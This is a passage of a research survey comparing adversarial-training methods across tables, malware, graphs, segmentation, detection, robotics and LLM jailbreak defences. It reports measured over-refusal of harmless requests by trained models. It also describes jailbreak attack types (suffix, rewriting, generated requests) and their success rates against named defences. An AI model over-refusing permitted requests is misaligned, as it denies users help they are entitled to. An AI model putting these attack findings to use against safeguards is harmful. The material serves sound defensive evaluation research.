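Studies of other tasks seldom retrain the methods that the CIFAR-10 benchmarks rank, so they only partly show whether the same methods win there. Most use one basic form of adversarial training and vary the network, the extra data or the attack that generates the training examples. The best choice often changes with the type of classifier or the dataset.

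A new task can change which alterations are allowed, the loss, and what counts as a successful attack. An image is still an image after any small change to its pixels, but a small change to a program can stop it from running. When a model labels every pixel of a photograph, the attack needs a loss suited to changing thousands of labels at once. An attack that disguises malware succeeds only if the malware still does harm.

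### A table row that cannot exist

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested neural networks on tables whose columns obey rules. For example, one dataset describes web addresses (URLs), some of them used for phishing. It has one column for the length of the URL and another for the length of the hostname, which can never be the larger number because the hostname is part of the URL.

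Suppose a classifier computes 0.3u − 0.2h − 2, where u is the URL length and h the hostname length, and labels the URL "phishing" when the score is positive (the weights are invented). A phishing URL with u = 24 and h = 22 scores 0.8. The attacker may change each column by up to 3 characters. PGD follows the gradient, lowering u to 21 and raising h to 25. The score falls to −0.7, so the label changes to "legitimate". But a 21-character URL can't contain a 25-character hostname. PGD's clipping step allows this combination because it checks each column separately.

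The best valid row within this budget has u = 21 and h = 21. It scores 0.1, which is still "phishing", so the classifier is robust here, but testing it without the rule would make it look vulnerable.

With a budget of 5, the opposite error is possible. PGD ends at another impossible row, u = 19 and h = 27, but the valid row with u = 19 and h = 19 scores −0.1 and fools the classifier. A tester who ran ordinary PGD and discarded the impossible rows would wrongly conclude that the classifier was robust. The attack therefore has to enforce the rules during the search.

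*TabularBench* uses two attacks that do this. One is a version of PGD that penalises broken rules and repairs rows as it goes. The other is a genetic search that evolves a population of rows, keeping those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. An invalid row counts as a failed attack.

### Tables: the order reverses between datasets

Simonetto and colleagues trained five architectures on five datasets, with and without adversarial training. They report that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in every case, but their own table has 18 improvements among the 25 combinations, two ties and five declines. These are the robust accuracies on two of the datasets, before and after adversarial training:

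| Architecture | Phishing URLs | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

After adversarial training, TabNet and STG lead on phishing, while TabTransformer and RLN lead on credit scoring. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. Five architectures are too few for a precise figure, but an architecture's score on one of these datasets is a poor basis for choosing it for the other. Some of the declines come from failed training runs rather than real weaknesses. For example, STG's clean accuracy on credit scoring fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and retuning might well restore it.

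*TabularBench* measures robust accuracy only on the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing URLs. A classifier that labeled every URL as phishing would score 100%, so a high score can mislead unless users also check the model's precision, which *TabularBench* reports separately.

Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic rows from five generative models, and rows made by Cutmix, which combines half the columns of one real row with half of another from the same class. Under adversarial training, Cutmix was best in 7 of 20 combinations of architecture and dataset, and using no extra rows was best in 4. No generator was consistently better than the others. In image classification, by contrast, the leading models get much of their robustness from synthetic images. The difference may be because the generators are worse at producing table rows than diffusion models are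 at producing photographs.

### Malware: the classifier decides which training attack is best

An attack on a malware detector can work in feature space, where it changes the numbers that describe a program, or in problem space, where it changes the program itself. Feature-space attacks need much less computation, but their output may not correspond to any working program. Even so, the results mostly don't support training on problem-space attacks instead.

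*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic of these comparisons. It covers two collections of Android apps, two ways of describing an app and three kinds of classifier: a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary. The features are binary (an app either requests a permission or it doesn't), so the budget is the number of features an attack may change.

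They trained the classifiers on four attacks. PGD and JSMA work in feature space, and JSMA tends to produce milder examples, which the model misclassifies with less confidence. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid produce realistic apps and were also used as the test attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for classifiers that use the DREBIN representation of apps. The budget is fixed at 50 changes for the neural network, 100 for the SVM and 70 for the tree.

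| Classifier | Test attack | Trained on PGD | Trained on JSMA | Trained on PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PK-Greedy | 32.6% | 59.3% | 63.6% |
| Neural network | EvadeDroid | 27.6% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| Linear SVM | PK-Greedy | 46.1% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Linear SVM | EvadeDroid | 49.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | PK-Greedy | 32.1% | 46.8% | 3.0% |
| Decision tree | EvadeDroid | 15.0% | 17.7% | 0.9% |

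Training on JSMA is the best all-round choice for the neural network but is useless for the SVM, where training on PGD leads by more than 45 points. Training on PK-Greedy protected the neural network well against PK-Greedy itself but hardly at all against EvadeDroid, so a benchmark that tested only with the training attack would have ranked PK-Greedy first.

Bostani and colleagues suggest that high-confidence examples help the SVM because they can shift its whole boundary a long way. The shift also lowered the SVM's F1 score on unaltered apps, from 86.1% to 72.6% after PGD training, while the neural network's score rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.7%.

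The budget also affects which method wins. With 85 changes instead of 70, the decision tree did better under PK-Greedy with PGD training (19.0%) than with JSMA training (9.1%). JSMA training beat PGD training in exactly 120 of 240 comparisons on one collection of apps, so an overall average would hide how much the choice matters for each classifier.

The features used to describe apps affect how well adversarial training works. DREBIN has very many features, most of them zero for any given app, while the alternative, RAMDA, is small and dense. To compare them, Bostani and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, the same quantity as the attack mitigation rate in *DUMB and DUMBer*. Among neural networks trained on JSMA at twenty budgets, 12 achieved more than half of the possible improvement against PK-Greedy with DREBIN, and 17 did with RAMDA. Realistic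 training examples also helped more with RAMDA. An SVM trained on EvadeDroid had 31.7% robust accuracy under PK-Greedy with RAMDA and 0.5% with DREBIN.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reaches a different conclusion about feature-space training. It found that gradient-based adversarial training had little potential against attackers who alter real programs, while its own method, AutoRobust, made a vulnerable model fully robust. AutoRobust uses reinforcement learning to find alterations to the programs themselves. The two studies used different classifiers, which could explain the disagreement, since results in the table above depend heavily on the classifier. The PK-Greedy results are a reason to test AutoRobust against attacks unlike the one it trains on.

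Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question for text, botnet and malware detection and found that unrealistic examples were not consistently useful.

An earlier comparison, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), did find an all-round winner. A multi-step form of FGSM adapted to binary features had fairly low evasion rates against every attack tested, while every other method was weak against at least one. Most of those attacks were also used in training, so this is weaker evidence than a test with realistic apps. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that adding correctly labelled adversarial programs to the training data reduced evasion on both of its datasets. This supports adversarial training in general but doesn't show which version works best.

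### Graphs: a leak in the earlier comparisons

A graph neural network classifies each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation database, from its own features and those of its neighbours. The attacker adds or removes links between nodes. Researchers had reported gains from adversarial training on this task, but *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the gain in a leading example came from a flaw in the test.

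The test nodes were already in the training graph, without their labels. A program could therefore store the original graph, ignore whatever graph the attacker supplied, and be perfectly robust without having learned anything about attacks. The earlier work used the clean graph less blatantly. It trained an ordinary model, used it to guess labels for all the unlabelled nodes, and trained the final model on those guesses, so the final model had learned answers for the test nodes from the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues found that this step alone produced most of the robustness, and that adversarial training without it could even do harm. All eight earlier studies they list used the same flawed setting.

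They also objected to the usual perturbation budget, which limits only the total number of changed links. On one citation network, a budget of 5% allows 798 changes, while most papers have fewer than three links. An attacker could replace all of a paper's links, after which its original label might no longer be correct. In an illustration on a small social network, a model trained against such attacks learned to nearly ignore the links, which made it robust but defeated the purpose of using a graph. Their own attack, LR-BCD, also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its number of links.

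Gosch and colleagues then repeated the comparison with test nodes that were absent from training. The table gives accuracy on the Citeseer citation network when the LR-BCD attack can change up to 25% of the links. PR-BCD is the same kind of attack without LR-BCD's limit on changes to each node.

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Trained on LR-BCD | Trained on PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.3% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
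| GAT | 29.4% | 53.7% | 55.6% |
| APPNP | 48.3% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| ChebNetII | 55.7% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPRGNN | 50.8% | 70.1% | 68.5% |

Adversarial training helped every architecture, and the best model scored 70.1%, almost nine points above the leading defence without adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 73.7%, slightly higher than an ordinary GCN's. GPRGNN and ChebNetII can learn how much weight to give near and distant neighbours, and Gosch and colleagues believe this lets the models adapt to the attack.

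Architecture mattered much more than the training attack, which never made a difference of more than about three points. On Citeseer at this budget, Gosch and colleagues' claim that a model is more robust to the attack it trained on holds only for GPRGNN. For each of the other four architectures, one training attack did better under both tests, and most of the gaps are small enough to be noise.

### Segmentation: an attack with a hundred thousand targets

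A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and its robust accuracy is usually the share of pixels it still classifies correctly under attack. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is poorly suited to attacking such a model because it concentrates the attack on pixels the model already gets wrong. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. A pixel the model already gets wrong, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99, while one it still gets right, with p = 0.6, contributes 0.4.

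Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built three attacks that avoid this, for example by leaving misclassified pixels out of the loss. Together the attacks form a test called SEA, which showed that DDC-AT, an earlier version of adversarial training for segmentation, gives no real protection. On the PASCAL-VOC dataset, the DDC-AT model had 92.8% clean accuracy but only 0.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, also found that several models with published claims of robustness were not robust at all.

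Croce and colleagues' alternative, PIR-AT, starts from a network already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. On PASCAL-VOC, it had 71.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for DDC-AT, and its clean accuracy was less than one point below that of ordinary training. The two models use different networks, but that alone can hardly explain so large a gap. PIR-AT also beat plain adversarial training on all three segmentation networks they tried, with as little as a sixth of the training time.

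Attacks with few steps seem less adequate for training segmentation models than for training image classifiers, where good single-step methods come close to PGD-AT. Croce and colleagues needed up to five attack steps and longer training to get satisfactory robustness from plain adversarial training. A model trained with two steps on the harder ADE20K dataset had only 0.8% robust accuracy at 1/255. LIET and N-FGSM may therefore not work on segmentation, and would need to be tested there.

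Halmosi and Jelasity conclude that training only on adversarial examples is key to any robustness, although it reduces clean accuracy. TRADES would therefore be interesting to include in a segmentation benchmark, because it has a separate loss on the original images.

### Object detection: too many differences at once

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them, so its loss has a location part and a class part, and an attacker can target either. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended adversarial training to this task and analysed how the two parts interact. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) compared three new versions, which organise the attack by task, by object or by class, with versions that attack the class loss, the location loss or both.

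The 2019 paper didn't give the number of PGD steps used in training, so the 2021 team chose the number that best reproduced the published results. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) compared several versions in one table, all on SSD, an early detector, but used 20 attack steps for the PGD-based versions and 10 for the class-wise one. As usual, the versions improved results under attack and worsened them on clean images. They gave little protection against patch attacks, which strongly alter one region of the image instead of slightly changing every pixel.

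Ordinary training settings also affect the scores. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), switching the optimiser from SGD to AdamW raised the score under a class-wise attack from 16.4 to 20.0 in one pair of runs and from 21.8 to 22.2 in another. Pang and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, so a detection benchmark can't simply copy training settings from CIFAR-10.

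### Robots: is adversarial training worth its cost?

A robot's performance depends on a sequence of decisions, and a small loss of accuracy can end in a crash. Earlier work led by Lechner had concluded that adversarial training wasn't worthwhile for robots. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer techniques had changed that. The techniques were larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, higher weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). They trained 456 models for three tasks.

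In the driving test, each network steered a simulated car through 400 runs. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, while no network trained with a large perturbation budget drove safely. Adversarial training harmed driving further in autumn and at night, which the training data didn't include. The larger network and the transformer best tolerated large training budgets. The smoother activation function made driving worse, and higher weight decay helped only at small budgets. The runs included no attacks, so they measure how much adversarial training harms normal driving but don't test whether it protects against attacks.

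The second task was recognising hand gestures that control a robot. Test accuracy comes from newly collected images, while robust accuracy comes from the original validation images under a multi-step version of FGSM with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
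| ResNet-50 | Adversarial with AWP, 8/255 | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8/255 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial with AWP, 8/255 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

AWP raised the large transformer's test accuracy by almost 42 points and lowered the ResNet-50's by ten, so anyone who benchmarked it on only one of these networks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

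Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. That seems right for driving but too pessimistic for gestures. Compared with the best ordinary model, the large transformer with AWP loses about five points of test accuracy and gains 89 points of robust accuracy. It is the best of 42 configurations, and AutoAttack would probably lower its robust score, but a robot facing real attackers would be much better off with it.

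The third task used certified training for a robot that navigates by laser scans. The guarantee is that the network never outputs a command to drive forward when a scan indicates an obstacle ahead. It covers every such scan, not just small perturbations. Wider networks were a few points more accurate, but none of the certified networks reached the 80% accuracy that Lechner and colleagues considered necessary, while ordinary training reached 85.7%. At the strictest safety level, accuracy was below 54%.

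### How the order compares with image classification

The comparisons on tabular data, malware, graphs and robots do not retrain TRADES or MART alongside PGD-AT, and they omit the fast methods that Pan and Yao ranked. They therefore don't provide a controlled test of whether the CIFAR-10 ranking holds in those areas. The comparison of DDC-AT with PIR-AT is also uncontrolled because the two use different networks, and the 2024 detection table is uncontrolled because its methods use different numbers of attack steps.

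| Task | Methods compared | Leader | Agreement with image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | One form of adversarial training, with six kinds of extra data | Cutmix most often, in 7 of 20 cases | Partial: adversarial training usually helps, but synthetic data is unreliable |
| Android malware | Training on PGD, JSMA, PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid | JSMA for neural networks, PGD for linear SVMs | Poor: PGD is not the best training attack for neural networks |
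| Graphs | Training on LR-BCD or PR-BCD, on five architectures | GPRGNN, with no clear winner between the attacks | Unknown: no shared rival methods |
| Segmentation | DDC-AT, plain adversarial training and PIR-AT | PIR-AT | Partial: multi-step training works, but very few steps may not be enough |
| Object detection | Attacks on class, location or both, and three newer versions | No reliable order | Unknown: training conditions differ |
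| Robots | Adversarial training with and without AWP and four other changes | Ordinary training for driving, AWP with a large transformer for robust gesture recognition | Partial: larger networks help, but AWP can do harm on smaller ones |

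## What do comparisons of adversarially trained language models show?

Adversarial training of a large language model usually means teaching it to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has disguised them. Comparisons on small open models suggest that several training methods stop most of the older automated attacks. A newer attack still succeeds on most requests unless the model has trained on attacks of the same kind. These scores are less reliable than those on CIFAR-10 because a harmful answer is harder to recognise than a wrong label.

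### Tokens, harmful answers and judges

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 but can't change a token slightly, so text attacks have to search through combinations of tokens instead of taking small gradient steps. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that studies of language models usually set no perturbation budget.

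The unlimited-budget test, used to detect faulty attacks on image classifiers, doesn't work for language models either. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that even unlimited automated attacks often failed on language models, and that human attackers did better. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

An attack on a language model, often called a jailbreak, succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, so lower is better. Another language model, called the judge, usually decides whether an answer is harmful. The judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the attack success rate, unlike robust accuracy on images, can be too high or too low.

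### Where each method places the attack

Most of these methods share a loss with three parts. One part lowers the probability of a harmful answer to the attacked request, another raises the probability of a refusal, and the third keeps the model useful in ordinary conversation. The first two are:

log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(refusal | attacked request)

If the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, this comes to log 2, or 0.69. If training changes them to 0.05 and 0.4, it falls to −2.08. (Real answers are many tokens long, so their probabilities are far smaller.)

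An early method, R2D2, trains on text attacks, which it has to keep generating as the model changes. This takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025).

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids the search through tokens. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and CAT uses PGD to perturb those numbers. Fu and Wang (2026) report in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that CAT took 13 to 17 minutes for each of five models with seven or eight billion parameters.

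The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should protect against attacks written in text. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation. For a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. The actual error need not fall with the bound, and solving linear regression problems is very different from refusing harmful requests.

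Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. It also avoids searching through text, but He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step attack still accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. Their version, which they tested on language models used as classifiers, needs 29.6% less computation per step but produces somewhat less robust models.

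MixAT combines discrete and continuous attacks. It rephrases a harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. For some batches it perturbs the original request instead, as CAT does. The rephrasing is meant to move the search to a part of the embedding space closer to real attacks, and PGD then explores the area around it. A variant called DualAT uses either a rephrased request or an embedding perturbation for each batch, never both.

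Circuit breakers train the model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content towards a refusal. They are a useful comparison because they are not a form of adversarial training.

### How much the testing code matters

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue for shared testing code in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Their first concern is that test sets are too small. Common ones have 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of the requests, in one case 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a ten-point difference between two defences could easily be chance.

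Small differences in set-up can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with several reasonable configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Meta's template, weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

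The chat template is the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, and the system message contains standing instructions to the model. Leaving out the system message changes the result by 30 points.

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge that small test sets make research affordable and are good enough to detect large effects, and that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed measures. These are good reasons to keep publishing small studies, but they don't justify trusting a ranking based on small differences in scores.

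*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) is a toolbox released in November to deal with many of these problems. It includes 12 attacks, with corrected chat templates and common datasets. A companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the published ones.

One error *AdversariaLLM* corrects involves token sequences that no user could type. Suppose an attack finds that the token "un" followed by the token "happy" works well. If the vocabulary also contains "unhappy" as a single token, typing the word produces that token instead, so the attack works only inside the testing program. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation, because tokens in the attacker's text can also merge with the text next to it. Earlier tools checked only the attacker's text and missed these merges. In 3,000 attack runs, checking the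 whole conversation caught 2% more impossible sequences, and 94% of the runs contained at least one.

Other corrections, such as aligning spaces correctly, make attacks stronger. Together with the stricter check, they raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, so the older code had overstated those models' safety.

The toolbox also fixes an error unrelated to attacks. Programs often process several requests of different lengths together, which should not affect the answers. With the standard code, however, only 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched those it gave when it processed each request alone. The fix raised this to 71%.

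Since there is no perturbation budget to hold equal across attacks, *AdversariaLLM* records each attack's queries, running time and computation, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample answers. The toolbox makes tests comparable, but users have to train defences themselves.

### Can the judges be trusted?

Using the same judge for every model makes scores consistent, but not necessarily correct. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, on 5.27 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. A defence can therefore look better partly because the judge scores its style of answer more favourably.

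False positives are a particular problem for attacks that collect many answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful. An attack that gets one harmless answer per request has a 1% chance of a false success. For an attack that gets 100 harmless answers and needs only one to be flagged, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. That attack would appear to succeed on most requests even though all its answers were harmless.

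*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem using 6,642 human labels. The team attacked four ordinary models, kept the answers that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, and had people rate them. Four judges other than StrongREJECT then rated a subset of 2,746 answers, half of which people had considered harmful. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

The near-chance result may not hold for all answers, because the test set left out plain refusals and other answers that StrongREJECT rated safe, which are mostly easy cases. The test set therefore provides good evidence about false alarms but almost none about how often judges miss harmful answers. The models also had no adversarial training, so judges could do better or worse on defended models.

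The result for StrongREJECT may be worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages the other way round. If the counts are right, people agreed with StrongREJECT on only 22% of the answers it had flagged. The counts are probably right, because the paper also notes that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises.

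A simple correction is to multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of answers it flags as harmful that are actually harmful. A reported rate of 40% becomes 20% if precision is 50%. But precision varies with the attack and the model, so researchers have to check a sample of answers for each combination. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for any new attack or defence, which seems like little work compared with running the attacks.

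### The main comparison

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compare CAT, LAT, MixAT and circuit breakers with their own method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT). They argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training request but start from too few kinds of request. A model may resist an elaborate attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

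DAT makes the requests more varied by using a second language model, a diffusion model that can generate requests to fit a given harmful answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each type of harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training, and applied CAT to those.

The DAT paper tested every model on 100 harmful behaviours from a public dataset, using attack code from *AdversariaLLM* and StrongREJECT as the judge. It tuned the training settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, so the tuning shouldn't favour DAT over CAT.

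The table shows attack success rates for Llama3-8B. The last column is the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Higher XSTest scores are better. "MixAT" here is the version that also trains on suffix attacks.

| Method | Suffix | Rewriting | Random variation | Repeated plain request | Generated requests | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
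| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the combined success rate was 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. LAT and circuit breakers appear only in the Llama results.

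The "any attack" column gives the worst-case rate, which is the share of behaviours that at least one attack breaks. AutoAttack combines attacks on images in much the same way. If four attacks each break 10 of 100 behaviours, each has a success rate of 10%. The worst-case rate is 40% if they all break different behaviours and 10% if they all break the same ones. In general, it lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates.

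Counting a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeds is a better summary than an average, because a real attacker can try several methods. But it also accumulates false positives, since one attack wrongly judged successful is enough.

DAT's lead in this column is too large to be sampling noise. With 100 behaviours, the 95% interval is about 27% to 46% for DAT and 68% to 85% for MixAT. But the lead comes entirely from the generated requests, which use the same technique as DAT's training data. Under the other four attacks together, the worst-case rate on Llama3-8B must be between 4% and 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT, so MixAT may well be more robust than DAT against those attacks.

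Training on the diffusion model's requests without CAT reduced the success rate of generated requests to 23%, compared with 32% for DAT, but random variation still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. Protection can thus be specific to one kind of attack. DAT needs both its continuous attack, to resist the older methods, and its generated training requests, to resist the new one.

The results are good evidence that CAT, LAT, MixAT and circuit breakers leave models with a serious weakness, and that DAT greatly reduces it. They are weaker evidence that DAT will do better against new attacks. A fairer test would use an attack that none of these methods trains on, such as translated or past-tense requests, which motivated DAT but are missing from the main results.

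One of the paper's experiments does support the idea behind DAT. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective generated requests per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. When both models complied equally often with harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of generated attacks and the second 39%. Both had the same amount of training data, so the gap must have come from the quality of the requests.

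### How the choice of attacks changes MixAT's score

Dékány and colleagues had reported much better worst-case results for MixAT. The table gives some of their scores for Zephyr-7B, another open model, under seven attacks, counting the plain request as one. The two versions of LAT try to preserve ordinary behaviour in different ways.

| Method | Success of any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100.0% | 98.8% |
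| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT (KL) | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT (SFT) | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Combining discrete and continuous attacks in training helped in this comparison. Training on rewritten requests alone stopped nearly all attacks that paraphrase a request, but suffix attacks still succeeded 55% of the time. CAT was instead weak against paraphrasing attacks. MixAT did better than CAT on both measures in the table.

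The advantage of MixAT over DualAT is less certain. All the attack scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 requests. In that case, the worst-case rates of 15.0% and 22.5% would correspond to six and nine requests. MixAT's much higher XSTest score is better evidence in its favour.

MixAT's worst-case rate was 7.5% on Zephyr but 77% in the later comparison. The two tests used different base models, but the difference is probably mainly due to the attacks. The earlier test did not include generated requests, and without them MixAT's worst-case rate in the later test would also have been 10% or less.

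Results also depend on the training run, and two models trained with the same method can differ by more than many methods do. For Llama3-8B, *MixAT* lists a released LAT model with a worst-case rate of 40.0% and another, which the team apparently trained itself, with a rate of 67.5%. The second model answered 84.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 63.6% for the first.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. It resembles the classifier in the TRADES example that always answers "positive". Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore the counterpart of lost clean accuracy, and a comparison that doesn't measure it can make a method that refuses too much look better than it is. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests, such as asking how to stab a balloon.

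Most of the trained models refuse far more of these requests than the originals. On Llama3-8B, DAT and CAT have the same XSTest score, about 20 points below the original model's. Circuit breakers seem to avoid this drop, but Hu and colleagues point out that circuit breaker training included XSTest itself, so the 67.2% score is weak evidence of how the model handles new requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the original model scores 74.8%, CAT 54.4%, DAT 46.4% and MixAT 38.8%.

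Even the size of this drop is uncertain. Without an added defence, Llama3-8B scores 66.0% on XSTest in the comparison by Hu and colleagues and 98.0% in *MixAT*. With CAT, it scores 46.4% and 48.4%, respectively. CAT therefore appears to lower the score by about 20 points in the first paper and 50 in the second. The teams must have prompted the model or scored its answers differently, and readers can't correct for this from the published scores.

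A model can also become less useful in ways other than over-refusal. Hu and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which CAT had almost no effect. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 63.8% to 63.7%. Fu and Wang instead had a judge compare the model's written answers with those of an older reference model, and found large losses.

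They trained six models with CAT and with their own version, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty that evens out the strength of different directions in the embedding matrix. The table gives each model's win rate against the reference model and its average attack success over six attacks, calculated from their results.

| Model | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
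|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |

CAT greatly reduced attack success on every model except Llama-2, where the reduction was smaller. But Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Multiple-choice tests may not reveal this kind of damage because the model doesn't have to write a good answer.

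The difference from Hu and colleagues' results could also come from the training recipe. Fu and Wang limited each embedding perturbation to a radius of 0.05, while Hu and colleagues limited only the number of attack steps and used a different term to preserve ordinary behaviour. Both teams call their baseline CAT, but a score for one version is not a good guide to the other.

ER-CAT looks clearly better on Llama-2 and arguably better on Vicuna and Mistral, but on Llama-3.1 its win rate is 16 points lower and it is no more robust on average. These results are more mixed than Fu and Wang's conclusion that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

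CAT and ER-CAT also differed in the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which was 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT. A smaller weight should preserve more usefulness by itself, so the improvements on Vicuna and Mistral may have nothing to do with the new penalty. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the two effects.

### Is there a controlled benchmark?

No published benchmark appears to retrain CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT under one recipe, as the FastAT Benchmark does with methods for image classifiers. The closest comparison of adversarial training methods is by Hu and colleagues. It uses the same attack code, test behaviours and judge throughout, and the models the team trained share an optimiser and number of updates. But the comparison covers only two base models, and the team proposed one of the methods being compared.

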